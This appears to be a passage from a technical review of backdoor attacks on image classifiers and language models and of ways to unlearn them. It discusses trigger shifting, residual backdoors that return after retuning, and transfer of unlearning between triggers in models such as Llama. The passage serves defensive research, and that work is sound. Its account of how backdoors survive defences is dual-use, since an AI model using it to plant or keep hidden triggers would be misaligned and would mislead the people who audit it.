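Some evidence for simple backdoors comes from changing the image rather than the weights. Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping* (2024), measured how much noise a trigger tolerates. For each triggered image, they searched for the smallest change within the trigger's area that altered the prediction. The average size of that change is the trigger's "effective radius".

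In tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the radius for BadNets was always much larger than the radius for the main task. Many imperfect versions of the patch therefore activate the backdoor, while smaller changes are enough to disrupt ordinary classification.

Part of that difference may come from the measurement. A search over the whole image includes every change available to a search confined to a small patch, so the smallest harmful change in the whole image can't be larger than the smallest one in the patch. If the main-task radius allows changes anywhere in the image, it will tend to be smaller for that reason alone.

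Not all triggers tolerate noise either, and a backdoor doesn't need that tolerance to work. Zhu and colleagues also trained working backdoors with a much smaller radius. Even ordinary BadNets triggers failed under some changes to the whole image. In a ResNet-101, ASR fell from 70.0% under the mildest of five contrast distortions to 6.9% under the strongest. Brightness changes reduced ASR much less, and it was still 74.6% at the strongest level.

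When triggers do tolerate noise, the reason may be the large score gap suggested earlier for natural triggers. That gap would link noise tolerance to functional persistence even if the backdoor uses many weights.

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, ask a different question: which input values have the most influence on the target class? They look for a change $\mu$ that pushes clean images towards the target label $t$ while keeping its total size small:

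$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_\mu \sum_i \ell(f(x_i+\mu),\,t) + \lambda\lVert\mu\rVert_1$$

For a linear model trained with squared error, they prove that almost all of this change falls inside the trigger's mask $m$ when the number of triggered training examples $N_b$ becomes large:

$$\lim_{N_b\to\infty}\frac{\lVert(1-m)\odot\hat\mu\rVert_1}{\lVert\hat\mu\rVert_1}=0$$

The change concentrates because the penalty applies to its total size. In a linear model, changing the input with the largest weight raises the score most for a given size of change. In the earlier worked example, the trigger input had a weight of 6 and each clean input had a weight of 1, so the whole change would go to the trigger input.

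But suppose the trigger used 12 inputs with weights of 0.5 each. It would still add 6 to the score and work equally well, but the smallest change would now use the clean inputs. The lemma excludes this case by letting the number of triggered examples go to infinity. It doesn't establish the same concentration at the poisoning rates of real attacks, which are often 10% or less.

The lemma is also limited as evidence about weights, because it is about inputs. A linear model has one weight for each input, so a trigger that uses few inputs also uses few weights. In a deep network, a small patch can affect thousands of neurons, and a trigger that covers the whole picture can depend on only a handful. Guo and colleagues extend the lemma to a kernel model, which approximates an extremely wide network, but that result is also about inputs.

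They checked the prediction on a ResNet-44 with a 4×4 patch covering 1.6% of the image. The change they found for the target class was strongly concentrated in the patch. But for about 47% of the samples from the target class, the highest peak was within the range for other classes. The detector therefore takes the highest peak over several images, and classified at least 86.7% of networks correctly across the tasks.

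### One direction in weight space

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* tests whether one direction separates the backdoor from clean knowledge in CLIP. The method first makes the backdoor stronger. Starting from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$, the researchers fine-tune on about 2,000 triggered images with the target label and get new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. They then subtract a multiple of the change from the original weights:

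$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau_t$$

A validation set determines $\alpha$. Only the distance along one fixed line can vary here, whereas gradient ascent can change direction at every step.

They tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet triggers on three datasets. They had fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on each dataset, with 3% of the training images poisoned. ASR was below 2% in all nine cases after subtraction, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. The BadNets results were the following:

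| Dataset | CA before fine-tuning | CA with backdoor | CA after subtraction | ASR after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 61.46% | 74.43% | 70.68% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.46% | 88.77% | 85.61% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet | 59.58% | 67.23% | 63.85% | 1.96% |

The 96% figure overstates how cleanly the two separate, because CLIP could already classify most of these images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 7.65 points of accuracy, and subtracting the trigger direction removed 3.38 of them, or 44%. The share of the gain removed ranged from 4% to 44% across all nine cases.

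The direction also transfers between models. A vector from a backdoored ImageNet model reduced the ASR of a CIFAR-100 model with the same BadNets trigger from 99.93% to 0.02%. It reduced the ASR of a SUN397 model from 91.20% to 0.99%, even though that model's trigger had a different target label. The vector must therefore affect how the model processes the trigger, and not only the trigger's connection to one class.

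Transfer lowered CA more for the Blended trigger on SUN397, from 74.81% to 62.91%, which cancelled nearly all the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, though ASR did fall to 5.08%.

The backdoor was easier to separate from clean behavior in a larger CLIP model. The whole model had been poisoned with image captions. Removing a BadNets backdoor with 1,500 triggered examples cut the attack success rate from 99.93% to 0.14% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.73 points, from 74.89% to 74.16%. The same procedure lowered clean accuracy by 2.41 points in the smaller model.

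To test separation directly, they divide the total change since pre-training into two vectors. The trigger vector $\tau_t$ is the change they subtract to bring ASR to zero, and the clean vector $\tau_c$ is everything else. Writing $f_c$ for the pre-trained model plus the clean vector, $f_t$ for the same model plus the trigger vector, and $f_{ct}$ for the model with both, they measure

$$\xi = P_{x\sim D_c}\left[f_c(x)\neq f_{ct}(x)\right] + P_{x\sim D_t}\left[f_t(x)\neq f_{ct}(x)\right]$$

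where $D_c$ contains clean images and $D_t$ triggered ones. They repeat this with both vectors at different strengths and find a large region of low error.

At full strength, $f_{ct}$ is the original backdoored model and $f_c$ is the repaired one, so the clean part of the error only compares the model's predictions before and after repair. The triggered part is more informative because it tests whether adding the trigger vector to a clean pre-trained model is enough to install the backdoor.

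None of this requires the backdoor to use few weights. For example, a linear model with weights (5, 1, 5, 1) gives clean images with inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 12. The trigger adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the inputs, which contributes 8 to the score through all four weights.

| Change | Weights | Clean score | Trigger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1, 5, 1) | 12 | 8 |
| Subtract the trigger direction | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 0 |
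| Delete the first weight | (0, 1, 5, 1) | 7 | 3 |
| Ascent on clean images | (1, −3, 1, −3) | −4 | 8 |

Subtracting one direction removes the trigger's effect perfectly, so this backdoor is completely separable. It is not at all concentrated, though, because the subtraction changes all four weights, and deleting a single weight damages both behaviours.

In the last row, gradient ascent moves every weight by 4 and flips the sign of the clean score, but the trigger still contributes 8 because the clean and trigger inputs are at right angles. The backdoor survives even though every weight changed and it doesn't depend on a small set of weights.

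### One direction in the features

If a trigger shifts a network's internal features along a few directions, removing those directions should disable the trigger. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tested this under conditions that favour the defender, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For each of four triggers and three random seeds, Yu recorded the 512 features that feed the final layer for 5,000 training images, with and without the trigger.

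Singular value decomposition, a way to rank directions by how much of the variation they account for, then gave the main directions $U$ of the difference between triggered and clean features. Yu removed them by multiplying the features by

$$P_\alpha = I-\alpha UU^\top$$

and tried between 1 and 256 directions at six strengths. The best setting minimised the sum of ASR and lost clean accuracy. In all four attacks this meant removing one direction completely. Removing more never reduced ASR by enough to make up for the accuracy it cost.

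The table shows the average remaining ASR, the sparsity of the trigger's effect in the network's first block, and the target class's average lead over the next class after one direction was removed.

| Attack | ASR after removal | Sparsity in first block | Target's lead after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.9% | 0.939 | −0.67 |
| WaNet | 68.3% | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| Blended | 88.8% | 0.000 | 0.44 |
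| SIG | 94.1% | 0.00002 | 0.75 |

Removal works mainly on BadNets, and a lack of compactness doesn't explain the failures. By Yu's spectral measure, a few directions captured the trigger's shift almost equally well in 11 of the 12 networks. The measure's correlation with successful removal was only 0.275 across all 12 networks, although it had been 0.976 in a single seed.

Spatial locality explains only why BadNets differs from the other three triggers. Its patch affects a small part of the early layers, while the others affect nearly everything from the start. Removal works noticeably better on WaNet than on SIG, even though both have sparsity values close to zero.

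Yu's own explanation uses the "logit-triplet gap", which is the target's original lead $m$ minus both the fall in the target's score $\delta_t$ and the rise in the best competing score $\delta_o$. The gap correlates at −0.982 with the share of triggered images whose prediction changes.

That is an impressive number, but the gap explains less than it seems to. Writing $z_c$ for the score of class $c$ and substituting the definitions gives

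$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o) = z_t(P_1h)-\max_{c\neq t} z_c(P_1h)$$

where $h$ is the feature vector of a triggered image and $P_1$ removes the top direction. The gap is exactly the target's lead after removal. A prediction changes when that lead becomes negative, so the two are bound to agree closely. What needs explaining is why the target still leads.

Another of Yu's experiments suggests an answer. A detector flagged 92.6% of triggered images, and Yu set all the features of the flagged images to zero. ASR was still 99.8%. When every feature is zero, the class scores are just the final layer's offsets, so in these networks the target class must nearly always have the largest offset, which makes it the default prediction.

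Triggers may therefore both add evidence for the target and suppress evidence for the object in the picture. Removing the main direction could take away the added evidence without restoring the suppressed evidence. Clean images keep their own evidence, which would explain why CA fell by at most 2.3 points. This explanation is an inference from the zero-feature result. Comparing the true class's score on each image with and without the trigger would test it.

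The main direction also overlaps heavily with ordinary classification. Its average cosine with the target class's row of weights was between 0.93 and 0.97 for every attack. The audit therefore gives little evidence that triggers use a separate part of the final features, even though each shift is compact.

This is consistent with the pruning results. Wu and Wang reduced the success rates of the Blend and SIG attacks to 0.46% and 0.28% in the same architecture by deleting neurons throughout the network. Those deletions can stop the trigger signal before it reaches the final features, while Yu's projection acts only after the earlier layers have processed the trigger.

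### Late layers without a backdoor

Several unlearning experiments find the largest changes near the network's output. Ordinary class unlearning produces the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show where a backdoor is. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found it when they made backdoor-free ResNet-18 networks forget one class at a time.

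Before unlearning began, they measured the squared gradient for the class that the network was about to forget. The last two blocks and the final layer accounted for about 92% of it on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. For the classes they wanted to keep, the same layers accounted for 95% and 79%, so the pattern isn't specific to what the network is forgetting.

The word "concentration" is misleading here because the last two blocks and the final layer contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights. If every weight had the same squared gradient, those layers would account for about 94% of the total squared gradient. The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore almost what an even spread would produce, and the CIFAR-100 figure is lower.

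Habbati and colleagues also tested whether the weights with the largest gradients are specific to one class. They selected the top half of the weights for each class and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared weights divided by the number in either set. Two random halves would have an overlap of 0.333. The selections for different CIFAR-10 classes had an average overlap of 0.397, and a class's selection had an overlap of 0.395 with the selection for retained data. Both overlaps are slightly above the random level, so the test gives no sign that these weights are specific to one class.

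This supports the general explanation for Lin and colleagues' correlation between clean and poison unlearning, which is that some weights may change a lot whatever the network is unlearning. The support is only indirect because Habbati and colleagues compared individual weights across the whole network, while Lin and colleagues compared filters in one layer.

Restricting the updates to the selected weights made no difference to the outcome. Networks were trained on random labels for the unwanted class, with updates to the selected weights, random weights or all weights. In all three cases, the networks stopped predicting the class, but five examples were still enough to identify about 93% to 94% of its images from the networks' internal features, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained without the class.

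If a defence works by updating a "backdoor" subset of weights, its success is therefore evidence of where the backdoor is located only if it beats updating a random subset of the same size. In another test, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the final layer, which had the largest gradients, and updated only the earlier weights. The network could still stop predicting the unwanted class, so updates outside those layers could also change the behaviour.

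## Unlearning the trigger itself: shifted and residual backdoors

Clean unlearning often leaves a trigger working. Poison unlearning, which runs gradient ascent on triggered inputs with the target label, usually stops the trigger from producing that label, so backdoors don't generally resist gradient ascent. But a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because the trigger may now push inputs towards a different class or start working again after a little retraining. In language models, training a network to ignore one trigger can also weaken others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each backdoor has its own small set of weights.

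### Ascent on isolated images

In 2021, Li and colleagues showed that a network can train on poisoned data and still end up with little or no backdoor. Their method, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, relies on how quickly networks fit triggered images. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. An image with a loss above 0.5 gets ordinary training. If its loss drops below 0.5, gradient ascent pushes it back up. This keeps most clean images near 0.5, while the network learns the trigger so fast that triggered images tend to reach lower losses anyway. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes it runs ascent on those and trains normally on the rest.

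Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 7.69%, compared with 97.73% after ordinary training. Clean accuracy (CA) was slightly higher, at 84.76% against 83.55%. The method did worst on Composite (29.81%), Dynamic (18.46%) and Blend (16.23%). Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's trigger looks like a natural pattern in the background, which makes it harder to isolate and unlearn.

In other experiments, the method did reduce accuracy. With half the training images poisoned by BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 75.31% to 70.52%. With a clean training set it fell by less than one percentage point, but in the *TARE* experiments the method destroyed the accuracy of a network with at most ten poisoned images.

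With 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, the method isolates at most 500 and keeps training on the other poisoned images. Gradient ascent can still outweigh that training because the objective averages over the isolated images and the remaining images separately. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, ascent on the trigger has a weight of 1, while the remaining poisoned images make up only 9% of the other average. When 70% of the training images are poisoned, that share rises to about 70%. At that poisoning rate, ascent left attack success rates of 62.28% for Blend and 69.36% for Dynamic, but only 5.02% for BadNets.

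Li and colleagues also compared ascent on a BadNets network with other ways of using the isolated images. They gave the alternatives the advantage of isolating 20% of the training set, because most fail with 1%.

| Treatment of the isolated images | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers on the rest | 99.12% | 83.64% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% |
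| Shuffle their labels | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.04% | 86.11% |

Fine-tuning on the remaining images hardly affects the backdoor, even though those images contain too little poison to install a strong one from scratch. Gradient ascent on the triggered images removes it. The backdoor's survival therefore depends on whether the trigger appears in the data used for unlearning.

This method starts early in training and continues alongside ordinary training, so it doesn't show what ascent alone would do to a finished network. Lin and colleagues started from finished networks, and their poison unlearning also brought ASR down to its 10% stopping point.

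Some of the 2021 results have a suspiciously low ASR. For four attacks, it was below 0.1% in networks that still misclassified between 11% and 19% of clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, at least 1% of images from other classes should have received the target label. The trigger may therefore have been pushing images away from the target class instead of having no effect. The target class could also attract very few mistakes even without the trigger. Li and colleagues don't report which labels the triggered images received.

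### When the trigger moves to another class

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that, in text classifiers, plain gradient ascent can leave the trigger working but link it to a different class, a failure they call trigger shifting. The ASR for the original target falls, so the defence appears to have succeeded.

The linear worked example shows why ASR misses the problem. Its four clean weights are 1 each, its trigger weight is 6 and its target is class +1. Suppose ordinary training on clean images keeps the clean weights fixed while ascent on triggered images of class −1 lowers the trigger weight. The table shows the scores of triggered images, where a positive score means class +1.

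| Trigger weight | Score, class −1 image | Score, class +1 image | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | −4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| −6 | −10 | −2 | 0% | 50% |

ASR is 0% in the last three rows, but the trigger still has an effect unless its weight is 0. In the last row, it pushes predictions away from the target class as effectively as it originally pushed them toward it. ASR doesn't measure this because it excludes images whose true class is the target.

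Nothing stops gradient ascent when the trigger weight reaches 0. With logistic loss, it pushes the weight more than eight times as strongly at 0 as it did at 6. Clean images can't correct the overshoot, because their trigger input is 0 and they produce no gradient for that weight. This lack of overlap protects a backdoor from clean unlearning, but it also stops clean data from limiting the damage done by poison unlearning.

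Zhao and colleagues prove that, with two classes, gradient ascent on the target class is equivalent to gradient descent on the other class, except in speed. Suppose a backdoor makes a model label film reviews "positive" whenever they contain the trigger. Gradient ascent on triggered negative reviews teaches the model to associate the trigger with "negative". The model then labels those reviews correctly, but it may label triggered positive reviews "negative" too.

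With more than two classes, ascent divides the probability it takes from the target among the other classes. Each gains in proportion to its current probability, as the gradient formula for class scores shows. Suppose a news classifier gives a triggered sports article a probability of 97% for "business", its target, 2% for "sport" and less for two other topics. Sport gains most from the first step, so its lead over the other two grows, and it gains even more from the next.

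If most of the triggered articles used for unlearning are about sport, the model can learn to link the trigger itself with sport. It may then label a triggered article about politics as sport, as well as the sports articles for which that label is correct. Zhao and colleagues analyse the case where all the poisoned texts come from one class. They conclude that the other classes compete and that the trigger ends up linked to one of them.

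After poison unlearning, a network may still detect the trigger but connect it to a different class. This trigger shifting is the reverse of the collapse of exposed models, in which clean unlearning may leave the connection to the target class intact but remove the network's ability to tell whether the trigger is present.

### How to stop at zero

Plain ascent in these experiments minimises the loss on clean texts minus the loss on poisoned ones. This objective has no minimum, because the poisoned loss can grow without limit. Robust Gradient Ascent, which Zhao and colleagues propose, adds a dynamic penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and a second term that stops the model from drifting too far from a clean base model. It keeps the ordinary loss on clean texts to preserve accuracy.

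In the linear example, the penalty would have to weaken the push before the trigger weight fell far below zero. How well this works depends on timing, because unlearning should stop when the trigger has no effect, and the poisoned loss alone isn't enough to identify that point. The clean base model provides some of the missing information, but a defender who has only the backdoored model would need to find a clean base model.

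To detect shifting, Zhao and colleagues add the trigger to test texts from every class and compare the model's accuracy on them with that of a model retrained without the poison. In the last row of the table above, accuracy on triggered images is 50%, while a retrained model would reach 100%. The 50-point gap shows a shift that ASR does not detect.

Zhao and colleagues tested BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The triggers were the meaningless word "mn", whole sentences such as "I watch this 3D movie", and a particular sentence structure with no fixed words. They compared Robust Gradient Ascent with retraining, plain gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, an existing unlearning method. They report that Robust Gradient Ascent consistently removed the backdoors and kept clean accuracy high across these attacks and models. All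 the tests used text classifiers, so it remains unclear how often plain gradient ascent shifts triggers in image networks.

Chapagain and colleagues argue that even a better-controlled ascent attacks the backdoor only indirectly. Their method adds a trigger to a clean text and trains the model to make nearly the same prediction, and form nearly the same internal representation, with and without it. In the linear example, only a trigger weight of 0 satisfies this condition, so the objective has the correct stopping point built in. But the defender has to choose which triggers to insert, so the method needs either the real trigger or a range of candidates that represents it well.

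### Poisons that unlearning leaves behind

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods developed for deleting private data. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 (355 million parameters) on IMDB film reviews, and poisoned 1.5% of the training data in the main experiments. None of the methods removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

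The title is broader than the evidence about backdoors. The image experiments used attacks that have no trigger and either make the network misclassify particular test images or lower its overall accuracy. Only the GPT-2 experiments included a backdoor, triggered by an ordinary word such as "Disney".

Gradient ascent reduced the effect of poisons aimed at particular images on ResNet-18, but it brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. When the poisons were meant to lower overall accuracy, ascent lowered it much further. It took a network trained with 750 such images from 81.67% accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. Continuing to train that network on the clean images instead raised its accuracy to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% that retraining achieved.

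The failure on GPT-2 may be due to limited computing time. Ascent starts slowly on examples that a model already fits with near certainty, as happened with Dolgova and colleagues' small model, and unlearning on GPT-2 was limited to one pass through the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't test this explanation. They propose instead that poison changes a model more than ordinary data does, and in a direction that clean data can't reverse.

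Pawelczyk and colleagues support both parts with simple models. For logistic regression on ResNet-18 features, removing the poison changed the trained weights more in total than removing random clean images did. In a linear regression, the change needed to undo the poison was nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data. This result agrees with the gradient-overlap account of why clean updates spare a backdoor, but it doesn't explain why gradient ascent on the poisoned examples should fail. They say that a defender must use those examples to remove the poison completely.

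They also developed a way to detect what remains of a poison that has no visible effect on predictions. They add random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to some training images. After unlearning, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each original image's pixels, and then

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

$I$ averages zero over these images if the network retains no trace of the noise, and higher if it does. None of the eight methods removed the trace completely, although most passed a standard test of whether a network retains information about its training data. A network can therefore retain information about poisoned examples even when ordinary measurements suggest that unlearning has worked.

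*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* disputes the pessimistic view of ascent. In CLIP, simple ascent on real triggered examples removed backdoors well, including BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. But ascent was unstable, and continuing it after the backdoor was gone often destroyed much of the clean accuracy. Subtracting a fixed trigger direction from the weights was more reliable. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that how well they remove poison depends heavily on the type of attack and its settings.

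Gradient ascent also often fails on unpoisoned data, which *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes to statistical dependence between the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept. When the two sets are similar, raising the loss on one also raises it on the other. This should be less of a problem for unlearning backdoors than for unlearning random training examples, since the trigger distinguishes poisoned data from clean data. But a photograph with a trigger is otherwise ordinary, so some dependence remains.

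Defenders also rarely know every poisoned example. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining without the known ones can then fail, because the remaining ones teach the model the trigger again. Schoepf and Foster improved a method that weakens the weights most important to the known poison relative to other data, and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. This suggests that some weights matter more to the poison than to clean data, but it doesn't suggest that there are only a few such weights.

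### What the unlearning data must do

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* examines which data could erase a backdoor completely. It treats the network as learning the clean task, then learning the backdoor, and finally unlearning it. Unlearning is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the original clean network on both clean and triggered images.

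This order differs from real training, in which a network usually learns the trigger first. The paper justifies the change by assuming that the clean and backdoor tasks are orthogonal, so their order doesn't matter. The assumption is least plausible for attacks such as SIG and Refool (the reflection attack), which the paper identifies as having low orthogonality.

The derivation uses the linear approximation of a network for small weight changes. Let $\theta_c$ be the weights after the clean task, $\theta_b$ after the backdoor task and $\theta_u$ after unlearning. The final output on a triggered image $x_b$ matches the clean network's if

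$$\nabla f(x_b)^\top\left[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\right]=0$$

so unlearning must cancel what learning the backdoor did to that output. On clean images, unlearning should change nothing. From these two requirements, the paper derives conditions on every image $x_u$ used for unlearning:

$$\nabla f(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \nabla f(x_u) \perp (\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

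with $\theta_0$ for the weights before any training. The image's gradient must lie along the direction in which the backdoor moved the weights, and at right angles to the direction in which clean training moved them. The update must then go against the backdoor.

These conditions are stricter than the goal requires. The first equation requires cancellation only in directions that affect triggered images, not a complete reversal of the backdoor's weight change. In the linear worked example, even a real triggered image fails to meet the conditions. The gradient for a triggered image of class −1 is at 63° to the trigger weight's direction because the image also contains the four clean inputs. Such images can still remove the backdoor if clean images keep the other weights from changing. The conditions make more sense as a description of the total update than of each image.

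An experiment with the paper's defence, BI-BAU, supports this weaker reading. BI-BAU trains the network on altered images with their correct labels, and extra terms align the alterations and weight changes with the backdoor. Across four attacks, the version without these terms left an average ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after brief retraining with some poisoned data. With the terms, ASR was 3.00% before retraining and 6.82% after, but CA fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Further terms that protect clean behaviour brought CA back to 84.16% and lowered the ASR after retraining to 5.50%.

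Unlearning does more damage to clean accuracy when an attacker deliberately makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network. Against two such attacks, BI-BAU still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to about 6% on average, but clean accuracy (CA) fell by 17.61 points. The defence could not change the backdoor without also changing clean behaviour.

### Backdoors that come back

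The brief retraining in that experiment is a general test of how thoroughly a defence has removed a backdoor. An experimenter fine-tunes an apparently clean network for a few passes on a small set that includes some poisoned images. If the network learns to respond to the trigger much faster than an ordinary clean network would, the defence probably left part of the backdoor in place.

The table shows average ASRs over ten attacks on ResNet-18, before and after this retuning. The last row is an idealised case in which the defender has real triggered images and trains on them with their correct labels.

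| Defence | How it works | ASR after defence | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adversarial unlearning | Trains on altered images | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Deletes neurons | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Deletes neurons | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| Path-aware minimisation | Trains with reconstructed triggers | 12.86% | 45.18% |
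| BI-BAU, for an unknown target | Trains on altered images aligned with the backdoor | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Idealised unlearning | Trains on real triggered images | 0.44% | 10.04% |

The paper's introduction says ASR rises above 80% "in most cases" for BTI-DBF, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and shared adversarial unlearning, but in the full results it does so in 12 of 30 cases, only one of which involves pruning.

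The idealised case confirms that a backdoor isn't inherently hard to unlearn. Correct labels also avoid trigger shifting, because they specify what the network should predict instead of the target. Even so, the Refool backdoor's success rate rose from 2.60% to 70.80% after retuning. Either part of the backdoor had survived, or networks learn this trigger very quickly from a few examples. The paper reports that clean networks resist retuning, but the table doesn't include one, so we can't tell how much of the 70.80% is new learning.

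Whether a backdoor stayed suppressed after pruning depended on the attack. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced ASR to below 1% for both attacks. Retuning then raised ASR only from 0.66% to 1.66% for BadNets, but from 0.40% to 92.50% for ISSBA, whose trigger varies between images. Deleting a small set of neurons seems to have removed what the BadNets backdoor needed, but to have disabled the ISSBA backdoor only temporarily.

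The backdoor existence coefficient measures how much of the backdoor remains in a repaired network's activations, but it often doesn't match how strongly the backdoor returns after retuning. For BadNets, the coefficient was 0.17 after shared adversarial unlearning and 0.62 after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, but retuning raised ASR to 96.90% after shared adversarial unlearning and only 3.60% after pruning. Across the seven attacks with both measurements, the coefficient was always lower after shared adversarial unlearning than after pruning, but the backdoor returned more strongly in six.

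Similar activations don't reliably predict how easily a backdoor returns. Pruning may leave most of the trigger's features intact but remove neurons that are hard to replace. Adversarial training may change the features a lot but leave the network able to relearn them quickly. "Residual backdoor" can mean either the surviving features or this ability to relearn them, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

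Other triggers may also survive. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* constructed alternative triggers for backdoored networks and trained the networks on those triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, ASR stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blend. The paper concludes that a backdoor occupies a wider region of the network's feature space than any one trigger, so suppressing one leaves others available. But this ASR was measured on the same alternative triggers that the networks had just trained on, so the training may have been too weak, especially since the idealised defence worked so well with real triggers.

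### Unlearning one trigger in a language model

If each backdoor had its own small set of weights, removing one should not affect the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* with eight backdoors in each of six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

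They removed one backdoor at a time by ordinary training rather than gradient ascent. In 1% of the training texts, they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Removal took 20 updates on batches of 1,024 texts, so the model saw only about 200 triggered texts. As a control, they ran the same training without triggers, and all the backdoors survived.

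In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects ran in both directions. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's, so general damage to the model can't explain them.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, kept working almost perfectly when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, while removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, so the changes that disable other backdoors don't affect it enough to stop it working.

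Transfer also occurs between backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, weakened both language backdoors, and removing either language backdoor weakened the lower-case one.

To explain which removals transfer, they measured how much each attention head and each feed-forward block changed its output. For inputs $D_b$ containing trigger $b$, let $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ when the model unlearns backdoor $b'$, and $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ the change when it unlearns $b$ itself. Their distance is

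$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}(D_b) - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}(D_b)\right|$$

A small distance means both removals change the same components by similar amounts. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was between 0.70 and 0.95. ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears, because once a removal stops trigger $b$ from working, the model's activations on $D_b$ should resemble those after a direct removal, whatever caused the change. The distance also measures only the size of each component's change, so two removals that altered a component in opposite ways could look identical. Measuring the distance on inputs without the trigger, before ASR falls, would better test whether it predicts transfer.

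The transfer is still evidence against completely separate storage, but backdoors could be concentrated in a few components that they share. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads was enough to suppress a backdoor. They also cite a study of Gaperon in which the heads that respond to the language triggers largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. A backdoor can therefore depend on only a few components, which clean behaviour also uses.

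Another explanation is that the model learns a general rule to ignore three strange words in a row. All eight triggers have that form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the transfer. In one check, they replaced the trigger for positive output with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, though removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The rule about strange words can't fully explain why the French backdoor weakened, but the check covers only one pair of backdoors in one model.
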